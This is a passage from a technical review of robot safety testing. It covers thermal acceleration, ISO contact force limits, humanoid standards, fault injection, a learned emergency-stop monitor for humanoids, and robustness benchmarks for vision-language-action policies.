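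That result depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.5 eV the factor is 26, and at 0.9 eV it is 354, so the same six weeks in the chamber could represent three years or forty. The temperatures used in the calculation also have to be those of the part itself. If a motor controller runs at 70 °C inside its housing in a 25 °C room, a test with the controller at 85 °C has a factor of only 2.7, and 1,000 hours represent less than four months.

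The formula also assumes that heat speeds up the same process that would cause the failure in service. At a high enough temperature, a different process can take over. A plastic gear may soften, or a lithium-ion battery may break down through reactions that hardly occur at room temperature, and the team rejects a part that would have been fine. Approving a robot that will fail in service is the more dangerous mistake. A robot can survive 1,000 hours at 85 °C and then fail in its first winter, because steady heat doesn't stiffen grease, wear down gear teeth or bend a cable half a million times.

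### How hard a robot may hit someone

The warehouse robot hands boxes to people, so its arm will eventually bump into someone. In 2016 ISO published limits for such contact in a technical specification, TS 15066. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), ISO carried those limits over unchanged into an annex of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" from that edition, reasoning that only an application can be collaborative, since the danger depends on what the arm holds and where it moves. The warehouse team therefore can't rely on a certificate for the arm alone and has to test the arm with the gripper, boxes and shelves it will be used with.

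The limits are largely based on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured how much slow, steady force caused pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. ISO derived a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body from this and earlier German work. The maximum force for the chest is 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg. People tolerate a brief knock better than a long squeeze, so the specification allows at least twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), which measured collisions with two commercial arms, accordingly allowed 280 N in the first half-second and 140 N after that.

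Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues set out the calculation, which treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh, with stiffness k. The robot has an effective mass m_R and arrives at speed v, and the body part has an effective mass m_H and is at rest. The flesh compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H) because momentum is conserved. By then the kinetic energy has fallen by ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass. The missing energy is in the spring, and a spring under a force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

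v = F/√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for twelve body regions. The chest has a stiffness k of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 40 kg. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. If the warehouse arm has 20 kg of moving parts and holds a 10 kg box, its effective mass is 20 kg. The reduced mass μ of the arm and chest is then 800/60 = 13.3 kg, and √(μk) is 577. Dividing the 280 N limit for brief contact by 577 gives a maximum speed of about 0.485 metres per second. With a 15 kg box, the maximum speed falls to 0.45 metres per second.

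The arm's speed limit depends heavily on whether the person can be pushed away. The specification gives a hand an effective mass of just 0.6 kg, so the arm knocks a free hand aside, and the formula allows 1.34 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that TS 15066 doesn't explicitly model a body part that is trapped, such as a hand against a shelf. They recommend treating it as infinitely heavy, so that μ becomes the robot's full 20 kg. The limit for the hand then drops to 0.23 metres per second, and the arm must also stop squeezing within half a second. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the final draft of ISO 10218-2 as counting any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, so a robot could meet that rule and still exceed the limit for a trapped hand.

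The robot's wheeled base is a bigger problem. Suppose it weighs 150 kg and drives into a standing worker's shin. For a leg, the specification uses the mass of the whole body, 75 kg, because a person can't pull back a leg they are standing on. The same model then gives a limit of 0.15 metres per second, a tenth of the robot's speed on a dry floor. A padded bumper can't make up for the extra speed, because it would have to compress by more than 40 centimetres, so the base has to detect people and stop before it reaches them.

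These calculations are rough. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's estimate of the robot's mass is often too high, which slows the robot down needlessly. In some arm positions the estimate is too low, which makes the calculated speed limit unsafe. The object's shape also affects the permitted speed, because the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. A box corner that halves the contact area also halves the permitted speed.

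Engineers also measure the robot's contact force on the finished installation. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, explains how to interpret the results. The tester places a force sensor where a hand or an arm might be and lets the robot run into it. The sensor sits on a spring under 7 millimetres of padding, and testers choose the spring's stiffness to imitate different parts of the body. In DGUV's example, the limit is 250 N for the back of the hand, measured with a stiff spring, and 150 N for the arm, measured with a softer one. If a reading is too high, the tester can slow the robot and measure again.

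DGUV recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft one, partly because the conversion ignores how the robot's control system reacts. It also warns that many installations exceed the limits only because of incorrect safety parameters. A calculation based on the intended settings would not reveal this error. To make results from different laboratories comparable, ISO (2023) has published test methods that cover the design and calibration of the instruments.

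The limits apply to a narrow group of people. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and ISO 10218 covers workplaces that are closed to the public or limit public access. That is reasonable for a warehouse, but a restaurant robot that passes these tests could still hurt a toddler. The data may improve, since ISO began revising the thresholds in June 2025.

### Robots that need power to stay upright

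The warehouse robot stays where it is when it loses power, but a humanoid falls over, so an emergency stop that simply cuts the power can cause an accident. Mint reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg) and that people in the industry worry about one crushing a worker, although manufacturers say they know of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. Limiting walking speed does little to reduce the danger from a fall. If a robot 1.5 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at 6.6 metres per second, nearly fourteen times the speed limit calculated above for a blow to the chest.

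ISO is writing a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. Carole Franklin of A3, a US automation trade association, told ZDNet Korea that the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, because the number of arms and legs varies and some have wheels. The standard's definition doesn't depend on a robot's shape. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, which they aim to publish around May 2028.

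Even then, the standard will leave gaps. The committee draft excludes non-industrial settings, extreme climates and freezers, according to ISO's summary. Meanwhile, Chinese manufacturers produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards similarly lag behind the technology.

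In July, ISO (2026) issued ISO 18646-5, a standard for testing how well legged robots walk and the fifth part of a series on service robots. It is the first international standard for legged robots, according to 李 (2026) in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Chinese experts led the work. The assessment includes stairs, slopes and obstacles, because a robot that walks well on a flat floor may do badly on any of them. It also covers whether the robot perceives its surroundings and makes suitable decisions, for example while inspecting a site.

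A good result in these tests isn't evidence of safety. The scope statement in BSI's *Robotics. Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots*, the British listing of the standard, rules out using the document to verify or validate safety requirements. A robot could climb every staircase in the test and still fall on someone when its battery fails. The first part of the series, BSI's *BS ISO 18646-1:2016* (2016), covers wheeled robots and is closer to what the warehouse team needs. It lists tests of rated speed, stopping, slopes, turning width and crossing a sill.

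China has gone further and set thresholds. Its first six national standards for humanoids, announced in October 2026, will take effect on 1 April 2027. 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) explains that five contain technical requirements and the sixth specifies a platform for testing humanoids in simulation. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), an interview in the Beijing Daily with a lead drafter, E Lei, gives some of the numbers:

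| What the standards cover | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | at most 0.5 m/s (recommended) |
| Top stable walking speed, flat ground, no load | at least 1 m/s |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | at least 90% success |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | at least 85% success |
| Moving heavy objects | 15 kg or more (recommended) |
| Updates on the robot's own joints and posture | at least 200 a second |
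| Time to compute a whole-body movement | at most 20 ms |

E calls these numbers minimum requirements. He says a humanoid can barely move below 200 updates a second, so that threshold excludes only machines that hardly work anyway. The limit near people is stricter, but a collision within it can still hurt. The contact formula limits an 80 kg humanoid walking into someone's chest to 0.34 metres per second if its whole mass is counted, or 0.40 if only half is.

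A threshold also needs a test method. A robot whose true grasping success rate is 80% has a 38% chance of meeting the 90% threshold in ten attempts, but less than a 1% chance in 100 attempts. The result also depends on which objects the testers choose and how they light them. In August 2026, the Securities Times report *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* said that work had just begun on seven national standards for humanoid test methods. Until those are ready, two manufacturers could both report 90% after running quite different tests.

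### What would turn a demonstration into a test

The G1 is a humanoid robot, just over four feet tall, made by the Chinese company Unitree. One walked more than 130,000 steps through snow in Xinjiang while the temperature fell to −47.4 °C, according to SlashGear's *China's Humanoid Robot Makes History With Solo Expedition In -53 Degrees*. It followed a pre-planned route and traced an Olympic emblem about 186 metres long. It wore an insulated jacket, with plastic sleeves over its legs to protect the motors and joints.

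On 2 November 2026 another G1, a development version, entered a robot climbing competition on Mount Tai in Shandong. The course was about 3.9 kilometres long, with more than 3,100 steps and at least 600 metres of ascent. In *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher*, de Boer (2026) reports that the robot overheated, its operator withdrew it, and staff carried it down. Nobody has publicly confirmed which part overheated. Unitree suggested that the robot may not have been specially tuned for the event.

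Air temperature alone is a poor guide to how these two machines fared. Motors heat up as they work, and in Xinjiang the jacket helped keep that heat in. A long climb makes the motors work harder and gives them little time to cool. The snow walk is therefore evidence that a G1 can operate in extreme cold while moving and insulated. It is weaker evidence that a G1 could stand idle for an hour at −47 °C and then start again, as a robot in a cold-storage warehouse might have to.

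It is also unclear how well the walk tested the batteries in the cold. The G1 runs for about two hours on one battery. At two steps a second, 130,000 steps take 18 hours, so the crew presumably changed the battery several times. If the replacements came from somewhere warm, the walk was a much easier test of the batteries than the headline temperature suggests. A test report would record each change and the temperature of the fresh battery.

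To turn either outing into a test, engineers would first write down a claim, such as "a G1 in its jacket can work a two-hour shift at −40 °C". One successful run would barely support it. If the runs are independent, 29 in a row without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of shifts will succeed. The runs should involve many robots, because units differ. If one G1 in five leaves the factory with a poor seal, a sample of five has a 33% chance of including no bad ones. Testing fifteen robots reduces that chance to under 4%, and testing each one twice gives 30 runs.

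Each run has to last long enough for the problem to appear. A motor under a steady load heats up quickly, then levels off. If it takes 20 minutes to get 63% of the way to its final temperature, it will be 22% of the way there after five minutes and 95% after an hour. A five-minute demonstration on a staircase would therefore show almost nothing about how hot the motor would get on a mountain climb. The test should continue until the temperatures stop rising, or for the whole mission if that is longer. De Boer also suggests measuring how long the robot takes to cool down, which determines how soon it can work again.

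The team should set the pass criterion before the first run. For the cold shift, it might require that the robot complete its tasks without falling, that nobody touch it except to change its battery a stated number of times, and that every part stay within its rated temperature range. The team should score safety separately, since stopping may be the right response to overheating. Engineers could also use sensors on the motors, battery and computer to identify which part to fix, which the climb on Mount Tai did not show.

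## Injecting faults and testing the emergency stop

In fault injection, engineers break or corrupt one part of a working system at a moment they choose and watch what the rest of it does. The G1's overheating on Mount Tai, by contrast, was unplanned.

### Choosing a fault and delivering it

Engineers first need a list of things that can go wrong. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 faults for simulated household robots, covering the motors, sensors, gripper and power supply. For example, a joint can lock, loosen or stiffen, and a sensor can drift or drop out. Each fault starts suddenly or builds gradually, has four levels of severity, and either clears after a set time or stays.

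Engineers next choose where to inject the fault. Programs inside a robot mostly exchange data as messages, so engineers can put a small program between sender and receiver. The one in *ROS Help Desk* (2025) intercepts camera or laser readings and corrupts, delays or withholds them. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), which covers tests of a driverless racing car's software, adds repeated values and constant offsets. An offset imitates bad calibration well. For the warehouse robot, moving the reported position of each box by 3.5 cm would reproduce the error caused when the camera bracket shifted by one degree on the shaker table.

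The timing of a fault can greatly change the result. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) disabled the cameras of simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T. π0.5 finished 21% of its tasks when the wrist camera went black at the start, and 77% when the camera went black after the gripper had closed on the object. The later fault can still make the arm drop what it is holding. A version of π0.5 trained without readings of the arm's own position did so in 29% of those runs.

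Engineers also have to check that the injected fault matches the one they requested. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) requested sensor delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds in a simulated pick-and-place task. The simulator had stored only 0.5 seconds of history by then, so all three delays were actually 0.5 seconds. Anyone who saw only the requested values would have concluded that the robot coped with long delays as well as short ones.

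Finally, the team runs the same task with and without the fault, from the same starting conditions. Joy also replaced the language model that planned the arm's moves with a simple script. Under delayed sensing, a slipping grip and unreachable targets, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs. The language model therefore did not cause those failures, at least in this one small task.

### What to measure

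The team should record how long the robot takes to detect the fault, how long it takes to start its fallback, and where everything ends up. Suppose the warehouse robot's laser scanner fails while it drives at 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to detect the failure and 0.1 seconds to start braking, it travels 75 cm before braking starts and another 19 cm while it brakes. Better brakes would shorten only the last 19 cm.

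The final state includes whatever the robot was carrying. Nguyen and colleagues score the impact of a failure as the probability that the robot, its load or a spilled liquid reaches something, multiplied by the severity if it does. By that measure, a robot carrying hot water should keep the bottle away from people even when it is working normally.

Testers should also keep recording after the fault clears. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated arm and later released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, even though the arm was working normally again. The fault had left the arm in positions that the policy couldn't reliably continue from.

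### Safe, visible and silent failures

A system fails safely if it ends in a state that won't hurt anyone, even if the task is unfinished. It fails visibly if it reports the problem so that a person can respond, and silently if it keeps running without reporting it. A failure can be visible but unsafe. For example, a robot might sound an alarm but still drop a box on someone's foot.

*Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) describes software that turns written instructions into navigation rules for a mobile robot. The researchers injected 37 faults, such as malformed data and conflicting times. The software rejected every one and kept its last valid mission. This is a safe way to fail as long as the old mission is still safe to follow.

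Silent failures need separate tests because a robot's status reports can be wrong. In *BT-Agent* (2026), some injected faults cause a robot's skill to report success when it has stopped short of its target or pressed a button only halfway. These faults test whether the agent in charge checks the outcome or relies on the report.

A frozen camera is another silent fault, because each image still looks plausible. Suh and colleagues compared a frozen image with a black one, applying each fault to the wrist camera from the start of the task. π0.5 finished 21% of tasks with the black image and none with the frozen one. The physical consequences differed far more. The arm displaced other objects in 43% of runs with the frozen image and 5% with the black one. It also pressed on something with more than 100 N for a sustained period in 36% of runs with the frozen image and in none with the black one.

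With the camera stuck on one frame, the arm's commands for the first second were almost the same as with a working camera. By about three seconds, their direction was unrelated to the correct one. A supervisor would have seen nothing wrong until late in the failure. A simple program could catch this fault much sooner by checking for identical frames, which suggest a stuck camera because noise makes every real frame slightly different.

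Suh and colleagues also ran ten trials per fault on a real arm. With the scene camera blacked out, the arm completed its task in nine trials, but in two of those it touched something it shouldn't have, which a count of completed tasks would not show.

### Corrupted messages and the early work at Carnegie Mellon

In robustness testing, engineers deliberately give software invalid inputs. They tested other software this way before they tested robots. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a tool called Ballista to test 30 systems, including several versions of Windows, and most of the systems failed more than 10% of the tests. In 2018, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues described in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* how they had adapted the method over five years and used it on 17 robots and robot software libraries, including humanoids, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles.

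Ballista called one function at a time with bad values. A robot hardly responds to that, because it needs a start-up sequence and then constant feedback from its sensors. The new tool, ASTAA, therefore let the robot run normally and altered selected messages in transit. Each test instruction set one field to a particular value in all messages of a given type between two given times. The values came from a dictionary of values known to cause failures, such as the largest possible integer and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation like 0/0). ASTAA then checked for crashes, freezes and violations of safety rules such as "the robot must not move while the emergency stop is engaged".

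The team analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. One wrong value in a single field was enough to trigger 42% of them. About 69% showed up as a crash or a freeze, but many of the systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that had such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without any crash. One robot's speed limit failed when its measured speed became NaN ("not a number"). A greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so the check for excess speed never triggered and the robot kept accelerating.

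Another bug could drive a robot's arm into its own base. The developers dismissed the report because they thought the input that triggered the bug was implausible. A few weeks later they triggered it by accident on the real robot, wrecking an expensive tool on the end of the arm, and then fixed the code.

Simple checks on incoming data would have prevented most of the bugs, and only 14 were clearly bugs that such checks could not catch. Most of the systems were prototypes, so the counts don't measure how common the bugs are in finished products. The team also did not compare ASTAA with other test methods.

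*Robustness Inside Out Testing* (Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, 2020) addresses the objection that an input that crashes a module is implausible. The method crashes one software module, works out which inputs cause the crash, and then searches for ordinary outside inputs that would produce them. On a rover called Husky, the navigation module crashed when the product of two numbers in a map update was negative or very large. Valid destinations in a strip near the bottom of the map caused this crash. Random testing would have needed about 60,000 tries for a 90% chance of hitting the strip. The demonstration was partly staged, though, because the team had to modify the rover's software to make it use those map updates at all.

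Later tools look for a wider range of failures. *RoboDx* (2026) mentions several that generate inputs automatically and flag unstable control or behaviour that breaks physical laws. *RoboVAST* (2026) tests a small wheeled robot by dropping laser messages or adding noise to them. Its separate safety tests measure how close the robot comes to obstacles and whether it hits them. However, Chur and colleagues found no robotics papers on load testing, which would show how much sensor data a robot can take before it stops responding.

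### Worn joints and heavy loads

When a joint is worn, the arm no longer moves exactly as the policy commands, even though every message arrives intact. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboStress, a simulation benchmark for such errors. It models four effects in each joint. Friction resists movement, most of all at low speed. Backlash is play between gear teeth, so the motor turns a little before the arm follows. Compliance is the joint's springiness under load. The fourth effect is an error in the torque the controller applies to hold the arm up against gravity, for example because it doesn't account for the weight of the load.

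At full severity, RoboStress doubles the friction, multiplies backlash by 15, cuts stiffness to a fifth and quadruples the gravity error. The backlash is then about 0.75 degrees either way at the larger joints, so a motor that reverses has to turn 1.5 degrees before the arm moves. At the end of an 80 cm arm, 0.75 degrees is about a centimetre, enough to miss the rim of a bowl.

Lee and colleagues combined these effects into seven scenarios. They ran each on 40 simulated tabletop tasks, with 20 attempts per task and three random seeds. These are the success rates for π0.5:

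| Scenario | Unmodified | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| No added faults | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| Heavy load | 44.1% | 56.8% |
| Temperature change, rising friction | 54.1% | 60.5% |
| Temperature change, rising backlash | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Worn gears, all joints | 33.2% | 41.8% |
| Worn gears and bearings, all joints | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| Worn gears and bearings, three joints near the base | 43.9% | 51.2% |
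| Worn gears and bearings, elbow only | 55.6% | 62.3% |
| Average of the seven fault scenarios | 49.1% | 56.6% |

Wear in the elbow alone lowers the success rate by 41 percentage points. Which joint fails matters just as much when the joint locks completely. Jo and colleagues found that π0.5 never succeeded with one of the joints near the base locked, but succeeded 87% of the time with one near the wrist locked. An average over joints is a poor guide to how a robot will perform if the joint whose failure lowers success most is also the one that wears fastest.

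The compensation compares the movement the policy commanded with the movement the arm made. If the arm keeps stopping a centimetre short, a small trainable part of the network learns to command a centimetre more. In simulation, this recovered less than a sixth of the drop in success rate. It worked much better on real arms, where average success over four tasks rose from 43% to 76% on a new arm and from 43% to 74% on a year-old one.

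Lee and colleagues don't explain why the real gain was so much larger. Perhaps a real arm's errors are steadier than the simulated ones, some of which grow during a task. The experiment also provides little evidence about wear, because the new arm was no better than the old one before compensation and deviated from its commands almost as much. More usefully, it shows that a brand-new arm can be inaccurate enough to ruin a policy's performance.

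Compensation also keeps changing the network during deployment, so testers face the same problem as with retraining. Higher success may not mean less harm. Suh and colleagues trained policies on blacked-out images, which improved success in some conditions but increased unintended contact in others. Lee and colleagues warn that their gains do not guarantee safety.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

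If compensation and every other defence fail, someone presses the emergency stop. On an industrial arm bolted to the floor, the button cuts the power and the arm stops moving. Engineers can test this by pressing the button while the arm carries its heaviest load at top speed, then measuring how far the arm travels before it stops.

A humanoid robot falls over when its power is cut, because its feet can push against the floor but can't hold on to it. Its emergency stop therefore has to use a fallback controller to move the robot into a stable pose. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes one recent project in which the robot stands with its arms hanging at its sides. Staff can then attach a harness and switch the robot off.

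That movement can itself go wrong. The floor may be slippery, or an arm may hit something on its way down. In Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens set out to find the moments at which a stop would work. They define the stoppability of a state x, meaning the robot's posture, motion and position at one instant, as a probability:

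V(x) = P(the robot reaches the stable pose within a time limit, with no fall, collision or joint-limit violation on the way | the fallback starts in state x)

A state counts as safely stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. This definition assumes one fixed fallback controller. The same state could have a very different V under another controller, such as one that first lifts the arms clear of obstacles.

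### How PRISM learns where stopping is safe

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with 29 joints, and finding it by trial on the real robot would cause many falls. The team's method, PRISM, uses a simulator instead. It places a simulated G1 in a state from a normal run, starts the fallback and records whether the stop succeeds. The monitor, a neural network, learns from these results to predict whether a stop will succeed from a new state.

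Most states from a normal run are easy to classify as allowing a safe stop or not, so sampling them evenly wastes effort. PRISM trains a first monitor on three runs, then finds where its errors are largest, mostly near the boundary between the two classes. In the next three runs it samples densely in those regions and sparsely elsewhere, then retrains and repeats. The team calls this importance sampling, but uses it only to decide where to collect training data, not to estimate how often stops fail.

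The monitor recognised 87.9% of unsafe states and 94.3% of safe ones after 54 simulated runs and 7,339 labelled states. Sampling the same 54 runs evenly raised these figures to 89.2% and 94.8% but required 12,564 labels, so PRISM needed about 40% fewer labels for slightly lower accuracy. When a number of labels similar to PRISM's was taken evenly from only 30 runs, the monitor recognised 78.3% of unsafe states, though part of that gap may come from the smaller variety of runs.

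In the real-robot trial, a G1 picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. On five runs held back from training, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but raised false alarms on 30.0% of safe ones. To label each state as safe or unsafe, the team copied it from the real robot's recordings into the simulator and triggered the fallback there. The figures therefore show how well the monitor agrees with the simulator about real situations, but not how often the real G1 would have stopped safely.

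More worryingly, about 35% of the states sampled evenly from 33 real runs were labeled unsafe. If the simulator is right, an operator who pressed the emergency stop at a random moment in this task would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of causing a fall or a collision. In the simulated version of the task, the usual cause was the upper body hitting something while the legs stood still. The fallback controller ignores the robot's surroundings, so improving it might increase safety more than improving the monitor would.

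### How far to trust the monitor

Engineers can make the monitor more cautious by moving its threshold. At the most cautious setting in simulation, it flagged 99.4% of unsafe states but also 38% of safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every warning would get little work done.

A figure above 99% is not enough to satisfy SIL 2, a reliability grade for industrial safety systems, though Sun and colleagues argue that it is. The grade applies to the whole safety function, including the sensors, computer and motors that carry out the stop. A 99% success rate is also enough only for functions needed about once a year or less, and this monitor has to be right throughout every shift.

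The monitor also depends on the simulator's physics. Changes to joint damping and motor response made almost no difference, but raising the floor friction beyond the range used in training cut the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. On a grippy floor, the robot's feet can't slide slightly as it brakes, so it tips over them. Anyone who moved the robot to a rubber floor, gave it another task or changed its fallback would need to collect new labels and check the monitor again.

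For now the monitor only warns a human operator. Sun and colleagues have not yet connected it to the controls so that it can trigger the fallback itself. The fault that causes an emergency can also disable the stop, because the fallback needs working joints, sensors and a battery. The variations in friction, damping and motor response were much milder than a locked knee or a lost sensor. Engineers who want to rely on the stop should inject those faults before triggering the fallback, then map the safe states again.

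## Testing learned robot policies under changed conditions

A learned policy can fail on a fully working robot because the scene differs from those in its training data. Engineers test for this by changing the scene and the task while keeping the robot the same.

### How a policy gets its score

Researchers usually report a policy's success rate, which is the share of runs on a fixed set of tasks that end with the objects in the right place. For vision-language-action models (VLAs), the most widely used set is LIBERO, released in 2023, in which a simulated arm does household jobs such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, and testers typically run each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Many policies now succeed in more than 90% of them.

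Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test keeps the instruction, objects, background and goal of a training task, and shifts the objects' starting positions too slightly for a person to notice. A policy could therefore score well by repeating a movement it memorised for each scene.

Researchers tested learned policies on a task in which a robot arm puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air at the usual spot. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still put the dressing in the basket. Nobody had trained these policies to refuse, so it would be unfair to count the runs as failures, but they suggest that neither the bottle nor the instruction had much influence on the movement.

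### Moving the objects and changing the task

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes LIBERO's tasks in five ways. It restyles the objects, moves them, rewords the instruction, alters the background, or sets a different task with familiar objects and actions. Zhou and colleagues used it to test the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and π0's successor, π0.5.

Success rates that had been above 90% fell sharply, in some cases to zero, when the objects moved or the task changed. In one suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after the objects were moved, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 units (probably metres) from its usual place, and π0.5 at about 0.4. The policies also couldn't combine skills. One could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both.

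Rewording the instruction reduced performance much less, but this may be because the policy ignores the instruction, as the run with "fdsgfdsgsd" suggested.

### Moving the camera and the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on the same tasks under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for four of the policies and the average drop for all ten.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA | Average fall, ten policies |
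|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% | – |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% | 60 points |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% | 40 points |
| Extra or moved objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% | 30 points |
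| Wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 71.8% | 25 points |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 23 points |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest are large. They move the camera to twice its normal distance or swing it up to 75 degrees around the scene, and a person might struggle with them too. Other changes tilt the camera by only two degrees. An average over both is a poor guide to how a policy would cope with a camera that someone has knocked slightly.

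Policies with a second camera on the wrist did better when the viewpoint changed. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of these runs, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. However, LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, moved the wrist camera and found that policies were highly sensitive to its position. The warehouse robot could do well on LIBERO-Plus and still miss its grip after the wrist camera's bracket shifts by one degree.

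Like Zhou's team, Fei and colleagues found that instructions affected the policies' behavior less than they should. On one of the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, policies almost never succeeded and tended to fetch the soup. Testing a warehouse robot only on requests for its usual box would not reveal this flaw.

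They also tested changes in pairs, with 2,000 runs for each pair. Suppose one change cuts OpenVLA-OFT's success to 60% of its normal level and another cuts it to 80%. If the effects were independent, both together would cut it to 48%. Measured success was consistently lower than this rule predicts, so testing one change at a time makes a policy look more robust than it is.

Further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall score on the benchmark's 10,030 variants from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose. The training data contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the higher overall score is weaker evidence of how the policy would handle other kinds of change.

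### Newer policies

The gap has narrowed considerably on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and, without extra training, 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. The best of the original ten policies scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a different type of policy, with π0.5 about two points behind on LIBERO-Plus. The ΔWAM policy succeeded in 96.2% of runs with a changed starting pose, a condition under which none of the 2025 policies had reached 50% on the full benchmark. Moved cameras and rearranged objects remain harder.

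Progress is slower when objects are moved or tasks are changed, the two LIBERO-PRO changes on which the earlier policies had failed. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports a 45.0% success rate across these two changes for its own policy, against 11.0% for π0.5 and 0.3% for π0. The new policy succeeded in only 20% of the longest tasks when objects swapped places.

Such an average is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) gives π0 a LIBERO-PRO score of 36.0%, over a hundred times the figure above. That score averages all five kinds of change, including the easy ones, and the π0 tested may have been trained differently. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports every suite and change separately, with 200 runs each, so readers can see where a policy does badly.

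Some newer systems use a general reasoning model that can be set to think for more or less time before it moves the arm. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), one such model completed 74.4% of ordinary LIBERO runs at a very high effort setting and 21.9% at a low one. Testers should treat the effort setting as part of the system, because an operator who later lowers it to save time would be running an untested configuration.

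### When completing the task does the harm

All of these scores measure task completion, not safety. A robot arm can fail a task harmlessly by stopping short of the basket, or complete one dangerously by handing a knife to a baby when told to. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), accepts robustness as evidence of safety only when a study links it to fewer hazards or less harm.

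A low success rate on dangerous tasks doesn't show that a policy is safe, because the robot may just be clumsy. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with matched scenes. In one pair, the task is to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a stove in the second. The layout and the required movement are nearly the same, so a policy that can complete the first task should be able to complete the second, but a safe policy wouldn't do it. The benchmark has 51 such scenarios in seven categories, including fire, privacy and contaminated food.

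Four vision-language-action models were trained on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks. As the models got better at these tasks, they also got better at their dangerous counterparts. π0 ended with 36% success on the safe tasks and 33% on the dangerous ones.

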